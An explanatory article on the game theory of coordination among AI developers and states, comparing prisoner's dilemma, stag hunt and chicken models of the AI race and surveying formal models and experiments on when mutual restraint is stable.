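# Coordination among AI developers and states: focal points, equilibrium selection and the role of a single authority

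## The games behind racing and restraint

Coordination among AI developers and states is the problem of how companies and governments could keep the development of advanced AI slow enough for safety work to keep up, when each expects to lose ground by slowing down alone. Racing means developing AI capabilities as fast as possible, while pacing means keeping to the slower, safer speed. Much of the analysis comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

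At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 20 January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but "would require some coordination", according to the Forum's transcript. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who expects faster progress, replied that he preferred Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him he could just slow down, Amodei said he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" that slows both sides.

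The economists Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026), their model of the AI race, with the same meeting. They quote Hassabis as answering "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. They also credit Amodei with saying that a slower course would be better for the world, but the Forum's transcript and the one in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) both attribute that remark to Hassabis. Amodei expressed a wish for more time and gave a reason for not taking it, but the explicit conditional support for a pause came from Hassabis.

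### One number separates two games

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and payoffs. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player, taking everything into account, including profit and the risk of catastrophe. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once whether to pace or race, without seeing the other's choice. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first, and *T* is the payoff to a developer that races while its rival paces.

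| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 0, *T* |
| A races | *T*, 0 | 2, 2 |

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a reason why pacing alone could be worth as little as 0. In the model, the danger at any moment depends only on the most advanced technology in existence, so a firm that stops while its rival carries on loses profit to the rival and remains exposed to the same disaster.

A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, taking the other player's action as fixed. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices in which everyone is playing a best response, so no player gains by changing its choice alone. If A's rival races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing, so mutual racing is an equilibrium whatever *T* is. If the rival paces, A gets 4 by pacing and *T* by racing, so A's best response depends on whether *T* is greater than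 4.

When *T* is 5, the table is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is each developer's best response whether its rival races or paces, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium, even though mutual pacing would give each developer 4 instead of 2. If both began by pacing, either could gain 1 by switching to racing while the other kept pacing.

When *T* is 3, the table describes a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A developer whose rival paces now does best to pace too. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one the developers will reach, so each needs a view of what the other will do.

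How confident must A be? Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B pacing. Pacing then gives A an expected payoff of 4*p*. Racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Pacing is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* ≥ 2/3. This threshold is the critical belief: the lowest probability of the rival pacing at which pacing is worth it. A developer that thinks its rival 60% likely to hold back will race, even though it would like nothing better than for both to hold back. (Game theorists also compare the two equilibria by how safe each is to play under even odds, a property called risk dominance.)

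For any *T* between 2 and 4, the critical belief in this table is 2/(6 − *T*). It rises to 80% when *T* is 3.5 and to about 95% when *T* is 3.9, so a stag hunt near the border with the prisoner's dilemma is hardly easier to play well than the prisoner's dilemma itself. When *T* is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the same formula gives 2, which is impossible for a probability.

Writers on AI disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic dilemmas for testing language models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one of its scenarios, a defence minister is negotiating limits on autonomous weapons. The minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival keeps to the limits, which brings a decisive military edge and prestige, so *T* is 5. *Against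 racing to AGI* (2025) looks at nations competing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can do. Its table gives 5 to each side if neither races, 3 to a side that races alone and 0 to the side that held back, and it calls the result a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Mutual racing ranks somewhere between 0 and 3, and for any value in that range the critical belief is below three fifths. A state that put the chance of its rival's restraint at three fifths or more would therefore have reason to hold back.

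These numbers rank the outcomes and are not measurements. People disagree about how much winning is worth. *Against racing to AGI* ranks racing alone below mutual restraint because it holds that the race carries substantial risks even for the winner. Someone who thinks the winner gets a lasting military advantage at tolerable risk would put a 5 in the same cell. Whether the real race has two equilibria depends on which view is right.

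The answer may also change as the technology advances. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm compares the proportional rate at which further development raises its future profits with the rate at which it brings on a disaster that would wipe them out. Suppose another month of work raises profits by 3% and carries a 1% chance of disaster. The firm then keeps going whatever its rival does. If the two figures are swapped, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, as in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh describe the problem in that high-risk case as no longer one of competition but of coordination.

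An observer cannot tell from what the two men said at Davos which game they are in. Taken literally, "I would stop if everyone else did" means that *T* is below 4. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say this, since it gains if the rival believes it and paces. Amodei's explanation fits both tables, because in both the best response to a racing adversary is to race. His stress on enforcement is slight evidence for the prisoner's dilemma, where a promise without a penalty is worthless, though a player in a stag hunt who doubted the other side would ask for enforcement too.

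### Chicken and the battle of the sexes

In both tables so far, pacing alone is the worst outcome for a developer. Suppose instead that catastrophe is almost certain if both sides race without restraint, but that if only one races, the other ends up poorer but alive. Swapping the 0 and the 2, and keeping 5 for racing alone, gives the game of chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

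| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| A races | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each developer now does best by doing the opposite of its rival, pacing if the rival races and racing if the rival paces. When each picks a single action, the equilibria are the two outcomes in which one races and the other paces, so mutual pacing is not stable. *GT-HarmBench* matches this game to brinkmanship, which fits because a developer gains by convincing its rival that it will never stop.

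Expectations also have a different effect in chicken. Pacing gives A 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and racing gives 5*p*, so A paces only if it thinks B is no more than two-thirds likely to pace. Growing confidence in B's restraint therefore encourages A to race, whereas in the stag hunt it encourages A to pace. A company that publicly slows down could lead its rival to slow down or to race, depending on which game they are playing.

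The battle of the sexes is a different problem, named after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings. Suppose both developers want a common safety rule, and neither benefits from a rule the other ignores. A prefers a rule on testing models before release, but B prefers a cap on the size of training runs.

| | B adopts the testing rule | B adopts the training cap |
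|---|---|---|
| A adopts the testing rule | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A adopts the training cap | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Either rule is an equilibrium, since once both sides have adopted it, neither would abandon it unilaterally. But they can still fail to agree on a rule if each holds out for the one it prefers. *GT-HarmBench* puts standard-setting in this category, and much real negotiation over AI safety probably has the same structure, even among parties who sincerely want to agree.

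### Common knowledge

The critical belief is what A thinks B will do. But B is also trying to predict what A will do, partly by guessing what A thinks of B. Game theorists therefore distinguish a fact that everyone knows from one that is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

A reading group meets every week in the same café. The organiser moves the next meeting to the library and sends each member a private message. They all read it, but a member who isn't sure the others have may still go to the café so as not to leave them waiting there. A member who suspects that others are reasoning this way has reason to go there too. If the organiser had instead announced the change aloud at the previous meeting, with everyone present, the members would have learned no more about the new venue, but each would have seen the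 others hear the news and so known that they knew.

The same gap can prevent cooperation in a stag hunt between developers. Suppose *T* is really 3 for both, but A thinks there is a 40% chance that B's *T* is 5. A developer with a *T* of 5 races whatever its rival does, so A can put the probability of B pacing at no more than 60%. A needs a probability of two thirds to pace, so it races. B is certain of A's payoffs but knows what A suspects, so it expects A to race and races too. Each would have paced if it had trusted the other to pace. Fudenberg and Koh start from a benchmark in which both firms' rationality is common knowledge, then relax it by letting each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops.

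Hassabis and Amodei each said on a public stage, in front of the other, that he would like more time. That made their statements common knowledge between them, but not their payoffs or what either company will do next.

### Companies inside states

The players in these tables may be companies or states. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms and note that the model may also apply to nations such as the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes states as its players. It argues that the mere possibility of taking over the world by reaching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first risks an intense security dilemma, in which whatever one state does for its own safety makes others less safe and provokes them to respond in kind. It adds that at most one party could win such a race and that humanity could lose control of the technology.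 In the terms of the first table, the hope of takeover raises *T* and the danger of losing control lowers it.

The company and state games are connected, as Amodei's answer at Davos shows. The "they" who would have to slow down in his account are foreign adversaries. If the United States did not sell them advanced chips, he said, the competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident the two could work it out. He treats the company game as solvable and the state game as the obstacle. The policy he favours would take foreign adversaries out of contention rather than reach an agreement with them. Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) reports that Washington had instead been easing its restrictions on chip exports.

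The earlier stag hunt between two American developers, with *T* at 3, can become a prisoner's dilemma when it is nested in a larger game that includes a foreign government. Suppose mutual pacing is worth 4 to each developer if that government also restrains its own developers, but only 2 if it doesn't, because a foreign company then overtakes both. The other payoffs stay the same. If *q* is the probability of foreign restraint, the expected value of mutual pacing is 2 + 2*q*. When *q* is below one half, this is less than the 3 a developer gets from racing alone, so the two Americans are in a prisoner's dilemma even though nothing has changed between them. Trust between the companies cannot fix this, because the problem is the low chance of foreign restraint.

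*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours on Saturday, 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development. The AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* pointed out that the leading startups could in theory slow down whenever they liked. It listed the obstacles to slowing down together: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and pushback from President Donald Trump, whose White House does not want to lose its edge over China.

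Governments can also change the companies' payoffs in the other direction. According to Semafor, Hassabis has called for an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. Under his proposal, the laboratories would coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks.

Players in the domestic game can also use the state game as an argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents that American policymakers routinely cite the race with China as a reason for light regulation at home, as Senator Ted Cruz did when he announced a Senate hearing in 2025. It argues that officials and AI firms use national-security language strategically. An argument can be true even if a company profits from it, but the company's account of the foreign threat is weak evidence about *q*.

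### What an announcement can choose

In the stag hunt, a public announcement that both developers should pace can be enough to make them do so, if it comes from a body they both listen to. If the announcement raises each developer's estimate of the probability that the other will pace above two thirds, both do best to pace, and no one has to be punished. A focal point, an outcome on which parties converge because each expects the others to find it obvious, works in the same way without an announcement.

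In the prisoner's dilemma, the same announcement fails even if both developers fully believe it, because a developer certain that its rival will comply gets 4 by complying and 5 by racing. Only a change in the payoffs helps, such as a penalty of more than 1 for racing alone. A focal point or public announcement can only help developers settle on an outcome that is already stable. In chicken, it can settle which side gives way, but it cannot keep both sides pacing. In the battle of the sexes, it can end the hold-out by singling out a rule, though one side then gets the rule it liked less.

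## When mutual restraint is stable at all

The tables in the previous section took *T*, the payoff from racing while the rival paces, as given. Researchers who model the AI race derive *T* from how much a developer gains by being first, how much racing improves its chances, and how much danger racing creates for everyone. They disagree about whether restraint can last, mostly because they make different assumptions about how bad a disaster would be compared with how good winning would be.

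### The case that the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The argument starts from the premise that being first is worth much more than being second. Skimping on safety makes a developer more likely to be first. It also endangers everyone, including that developer, but the developer's share of the harm is smaller than its gain. Without an enforceable agreement, each developer therefore races.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The chance of disaster depends on how careful the winning team was. Extra teams can raise the danger, and so can enmity between them, meaning how much each would mind another team winning. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. *Are we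 Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model doesn't allow the harm of a disaster to exceed the value of winning. That restriction favours racing from the outset.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, reduce the stability of mutual restraint to one inequality. In their model, two countries each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive *A*, while the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other’s chance is *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe.

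By accelerating, a country improves its chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than *c* and a stag hunt if it is smaller. Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, figures chosen only for illustration. The gain is then 0.3 × 8, or 2.4, and one country's payoffs are:

| | Both pace | It races alone | It paces alone | Both race |
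|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | 6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 5 |
| *c* = 3 | 6 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 3 |

With *c* at 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and with *c* at 3 it is a stag hunt.

In the model, restraint also requires each country to trust that its rival will pace. A country that races gains 2.4 whatever its rival does. It loses *c* only if the rival paces, because a racing rival would create the danger anyway. Pacing is therefore worthwhile if the probability of the rival pacing is at least 2.4/*c*. This threshold is 80% when *c* is 3, and it falls to 50% only when *c* reaches 4.8.

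Despite the paper's title, the RAND model yields a prisoner's dilemma only for some values, and Abraham and colleagues don't estimate the true values. They also acknowledge that *c* might be higher when both countries race than when only one does. If the second racer added more than 2.4 to each country's expected loss, pacing would be the better response to racing. The stag hunt would then become a game in which pacing is always best, and the prisoner's dilemma would become chicken.

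Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again whether to race in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose each threatens to race forever once the other has raced. A country that breaks away then has a head start for only one round, which matters only if AGI arrives in that round. If *c* stays at 1, the chance of arrival is one in ten per round, and any profits along the way are ignored, breaking away gains 0.24 on average but leads to a loss of 1. Restraint is therefore stable, even though the same numbers make a prisoner's dilemma when the countries choose only once. If the chance of arrival is one in two, the gain is 1.2 and restraint fails. An agreement should therefore be easier to keep while AGI looks distant. The result depends on each country noticing quickly when the other speeds up, and the model unrealistically keeps the chance of arrival the same however fast the countries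 go.

A bleaker model removes the catastrophe from the decision altogether. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two developers each decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the game. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) sets out the payoffs on both sides. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *S* the follower's share of it, π the probability that it is safe, *D* the loss in a catastrophe and *I* the leader's investment:

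- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

*D* cancels out of the difference between the leader's and the follower's expected payoffs. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect a developer's choice between leading and following, because it suffers the same loss either way. If *S* is 0, π is 0.8, *I* is 1 and *D* is 20, a developer prefers leading to following once *V* exceeds 1.25, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only once *V* exceeds 6.25. If *V* is 3, the leader expects to lose 2.6 and the follower 4. The range between the two thresholds is the "Suicide Region" in the title of the 2025 paper.

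The algebra is right, but the comparison leaves out the case in which neither developer deploys. The shared loss *D* cancels because at least one developer deploys in every case compared. In the RAND model, where both countries can hold back, that loss affects the comparison again. An argument that starts from "they will build it anyway" assumes that restraint fails, so it can't show that restraint fails.

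Other versions put more weight on relative position. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma in which each cares more about its relative capability than about absolute safety, and calls slowing automation "a futile goal". *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that the two countries sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the highest growth. A state that cared only about its lead would have no reason to fear a disaster that hit both sides equally. Few governments can be that indifferent to their own destruction, so this premise is too strong if the danger includes human extinction.

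### The case that it is not

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to superintelligence. Suppose winning the race is worth 1, losing it is worth −1, and a disaster in which the winner loses control of its AI is worth −9. If neither side builds superintelligence, each gets 0. If one side builds it alone and the chance of losing control is *q*, its expected payoff is (1 − *q*) − 9*q*, or 1 − 10*q*. Building alone therefore beats mutual restraint only if *q* is below 10%. Above 10%, the game is a stag hunt. If a disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1%.

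The essay is a reply to people such as Hunter Ash, a writer who argued that deterrence cannot work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The threshold would be 50% if a disaster were as bad as winning is good. For anyone who thinks extinction is far worse than that, mutual restraint can be stable at a much lower probability of doom.

But being a stag hunt doesn't make restraint likely. The critical belief in this model, meaning how confident a side must be that the other will hold back, is (1 − *q*)/9*q*. At a risk of 11%, just above the 10% threshold for a stag hunt, a side must be 90% confident. At 15% it needs 63%, and at 20% it needs 44%. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more. Someone who gave exactly 10% and thought doom nine times as bad as winning is good would be at the threshold, where pacing is worthwhile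 only if the rival is certain to pace.

The essay also observes that the fear of losing can never turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because the line between the two games depends on how a win compares with a disaster. That's correct, but the fear makes restraint harder to reach. If losing is worth −3 instead of −1, the critical belief at a 20% risk rises from 44% to 62%. A government that dreads domination by its rival may sincerely prefer a mutual pause and still need much more reassurance before joining one.

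A commenter on the essay objected that the benefit of winning might equal or exceed the harm of a disaster, for example to someone who expects superintelligence to let them live almost indefinitely. The author replied that government leaders are not taking life extension into account, though heads of AI companies might well be. If so, a company could be in a prisoner's dilemma while its government is in a stag hunt, even if the two agree about every risk.

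Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which two states decide whether to race towards superintelligence or accept a moratorium. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, while pausing carries none. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and let the harm from losing control be any multiple of that value. When the states are evenly matched, the winner's advantage and technological uncertainty also matter. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. Technological uncertainty is how unsure the states are about what building superintelligence would take.

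The formulas in their appendix give these cutoffs for the cost of losing control:

| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | Only racing is stable | Both are stable | Only pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

Even in a winner-takes-all race, a moratorium can be stable if losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Sharing the benefits lowers that threshold. Uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also lowers it, because a state that cuts corners is then less sure of pulling ahead.

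The middle range can disappear when one state is well ahead. If technological uncertainty is 0.1 and the leader would have an 88% chance of winning at equal speeds, the same formulas give a range, from about 1.4 to 3.6, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard's best hope is to overtake the leader once it has slowed down. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion.

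The model assumes that when both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, safely, and collects the full benefit. This makes a moratorium look more attractive by leaving out any loss from delay. If a pause delayed medical advances by decades, states would accept it only if the danger were greater than the model implies.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as harmful, so the conditions for a moratorium may be closer to being met than people think. Their evidence from governments includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and that year's Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Public letters and polls show wider concern, but they are weak evidence of how a government would weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of losing to a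 rival.

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, approaches the dispute by considering how many people would have to agree. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) names four who say that AI poses a huge danger while racing to build it: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei. She asks whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if they talked it over and decided they wanted one. She accepts that China's leader would have to agree too, but doubts that he is beyond reach, reason or incentives.

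Her point is a good argument against the idea that coordination is hopeless because the race is a vast impersonal force. Five people can meet in one room, which would help greatly in a stag hunt but would not remove the temptation to break an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma. They also answer to boards, investors and officials, who might replace a chief executive who stopped.

Grace's case depends on the payoffs as well as the number of people. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. If winning the race might destroy the winner, the fact that everyone is racing doesn't prove that winning is worthwhile.

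These models make a strong case against calling the race a prisoner's dilemma without saying how bad a disaster would be. They don't establish that it is a stag hunt, but people's stated views of the danger give some indication of which game it is. Anyone who believes that a race carries a 15% risk of human extinction, and that extinction is many times worse than winning is good, has little ground for claiming that racing is the best response to a rival's restraint, though someone who puts the risk at 1% may have good grounds for that claim.

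### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

In most of these models, each side chooses a course once and keeps to it. Real developers can change speed as they watch one another, and safety research advances in the meantime. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 24 September 2026) includes both features. A firm in this model can slow down, pause and resume at any time, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stopped could never restart.

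Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0, a complete pause, to 1, racing at full speed. A firm's capability is the sum of all its progress so far, and the frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1 that neither firm can change. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, a disaster can happen at any time. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster arrives, stays the same or rises as the frontier gets further ahead of the threshold. If the firms pause above the threshold, the danger remains until the threshold catches up.

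In the model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, which is their only reason to avoid one. Until then, a firm earns exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ) per unit of time, where *A*ᵢ is its own capability and *A*ⱼ is its rival's. When a firm develops at full speed, its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and a rival at full speed reduces that growth rate by β, which is smaller than α. The firm discounts future profits at rate *r*.

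If both firms race, each one's profits grow at α − β. If both pace at the speed of safety, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no risk. Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth and exposes both firms to disaster. Because the hazard may rise during the race, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the changing one.

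Their main theorem divides the possibilities into three regions:

| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the point at which the firms would rather pace together than race together. Suppose they are level at the threshold. Either firm can guarantee itself at least the payoff from joint racing by always racing, so neither will keep pacing if joint racing is worth more than joint pacing. If joint racing is worth less, neither firm benefits from breaking away, because its rival would notice at once and race too, and it would face the danger without gaining a lead.

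This version of the model has no prisoner's dilemma when the firms start level at the threshold. In the racing-only region, the firms would rather both race than both pace, even if everyone else would prefer them to slow down, so reassurance would not help. The dilemma can return when a firm can hide its progress long enough to build a lead, so delays in observing a rival matter.

The upper cutoff concerns a leader at the threshold whose rival is behind and will never stop racing. By slowing to the speed of safety, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)α of profit growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. If the hazard exceeds the lost growth, the leader does better by slowing for a while, so perpetual racing by both firms is no longer stable.

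In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so both racing and pacing are stable. With a discount rate of 3, joint pacing from the threshold is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 per unit of initial profit and joint racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.3448, so both firms would prefer joint pacing.

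A leader that slows down alone still does worse than if it races. In the example, the leader starts at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader slows to half speed while the rival races, the rival closes the gap after 0.2 units of time. During that period the leader's profit stays constant, because its own progress adds exactly as much as the rival's takes away. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, without its head start. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately.

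But the loss is only about 1.5%. If the rival had joined the leader in pacing once it caught up, the same slowdown would have been worth about 0.370. These figures imply that the leader should try slowing down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to join it. That threshold is far below the critical beliefs in the one-shot models, because the leader can see what its rival does and return to racing before it has lost much. A brief slowdown therefore loses little as a test of a rival's intentions, provided that observation is fast and the lead is small.

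A higher hazard, faster progress on safety and more patient firms all favour pacing over racing. Faster safety work reduces what a firm gives up by waiting for it. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same profit parameters, raising *g* from one half to three quarters halves the cutoffs, to 0.25 and 0.5, and leaves pacing as the only stable outcome. But when the hazard starts from zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as a firm at full speed. Patience matters because the worst danger comes later in the race, and an impatient firm gives little weight to later danger.

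With a constant hazard, fiercer competition (a higher β) lowers the first cutoff and leaves the second unchanged, so pacing becomes possible at a lower level of risk. This is because each firm's progress cancels more of the other's profit, which makes racing together less attractive. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, by contrast, enmity makes disaster more likely. Fudenberg and Koh's result depends on rivals responding at once, so that neither firm wins the prize that enmity makes tempting.

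The hazards in the theorem are very high by ordinary standards. Suppose that racing would make a firm's profits grow at a continuous rate of 100% a year, that an equally fast rival would take away half of that growth, and that safety moves at half the maximum speed. The lower cutoff is then 0.25 a year, equivalent to a 22% chance of disaster within twelve months. Below that, profit alone gives the firms no reason to pace, even if most people would find the risk appalling. The cutoff would be lower if the firms also cared about the people a disaster would kill, since Fudenberg and Koh note that any such concern would make pacing easier to sustain.

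Whether firms pace also depends on where they start. Even where firms at the threshold would keep pacing, a firm whose capabilities are already far beyond what safety research can handle may prefer to keep racing. If it stopped, it would give up growth and still have to endure a long period of danger before safety caught up.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see the safety threshold and know how fast it is moving. Nobody can locate the point at which AI becomes dangerous so precisely. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied the effect of this kind of uncertainty in a laboratory experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put people in groups of ten and let each contribute chips, at a personal cost, to a common pool. If the pool reached a threshold, everyone escaped a large loss. The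 players could first announce targets and make pledges, but neither was binding.

In one version, the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In another, they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Groups that knew the threshold usually raised enough to avoid the loss, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no comparable effect. In a second experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range of possible thresholds. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow, but almost always failed to when it was wide.

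The reason is that a single contribution can make more difference when the threshold is known. If the threshold is 150 and the pool stands at 149, one more chip saves the whole group. Each player who expects the others to contribute has a strong reason to do the same, as in a stag hunt. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, another chip improves the group's chances by only one percentage point. That improvement may be well worth a chip to ten people together but not to the one who contributes it, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

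This finding only partly applies to AI. In the experiment, ten people each contribute a small part of one total, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger depends only on the most advanced firm. If two firms are level and one speeds up, that firm alone moves the frontier and exposes itself to all of the added risk. It has less chance to benefit from the other's restraint than a player who keeps back a few chips. The laboratory race described in the next section, in which people choose between Safe and Unsafe steps, is closer to the decision that developers face.

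Uncertainty about the danger threshold could still undermine restraint between two firms. A firm that believes the threshold is much further on will see little danger in continuing and may rationally race past the point where its rival stopped. Even if both firms are equally unsure, a small step forward seems to add only a little risk, so neither can easily tell when the other has gone too far. Other kinds of uncertainty can encourage restraint. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states that are less sure how to build superintelligence have less reason to race for it.

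The contrast between uncertain thresholds and uncertain losses also helps show which disagreements about AI risk matter most. The expected size of a disaster helps determine whether restraint can be stable, but developers don't need to know the exact size if they agree that it would be very large. It is much more important that they agree on which capabilities would create the danger.

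## Choosing between two stable outcomes under uncertainty

Under Fudenberg and Koh's theorem, pacing and racing are both stable when danger is in a middle range. Two developers in that range would both rather pace, but each has to act without being sure what the other will do. In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory of equilibrium selection, or how players end up at one of several equilibria. Their theory uses two properties, payoff dominance and risk dominance, which can favour different outcomes.

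### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for every player than the alternative. In the stag hunt from the first section, where *T* is 3, mutual pacing is payoff-dominant because it gives each developer 4, while mutual racing gives each 2.

The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. If both developers are pacing and A switches to racing, A's payoff drops from 4 to 3, a loss of 1. If both are racing and A switches to pacing, its payoff drops from 2 to 0, a loss of 2. B faces the same losses. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for pacing and 2 × 2 = 4 for racing, so racing is risk-dominant even though both developers prefer pacing.

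The better outcome can be the riskier one because payoff dominance ignores the payoffs when players choose different actions. Suppose a developer that paced alone got 1.5 instead of 0. The payoffs from mutual pacing and mutual racing would not change, but the loss from pacing alone would fall to 0.5, and the product for racing to 0.25. Pacing would then be risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant.

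When both players have the same payoffs, pacing is risk-dominant if the critical belief is below one half, because a developer that thought its rival equally likely to pace or race would pace. When their payoffs differ, pacing is risk-dominant if their two critical beliefs add up to less than 1. Suppose the leader would lose 3 by breaking away from mutual pacing and the laggard only 1, while either would lose 2 by pacing alone in a race. The leader's critical belief is then 2/5 and the laggard's is 2/3, which add up to about 1.07. Racing is therefore narrowly risk-dominant, even though the leader would pace at even odds.

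Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority where it conflicts with risk dominance, so their theory predicts that developers in a stag hunt will pace. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, points out that the theory would be just as coherent without that priority and would then predict racing. He doubts that theory alone can settle the matter.

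### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, designed a race simple enough to analyse mathematically and paid people to play it. Two players act as competing companies. In each round, they simultaneously choose between Safe development, which moves them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. Unsafe also earns more in each round, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival plays Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival plays Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is further ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie split the prize.

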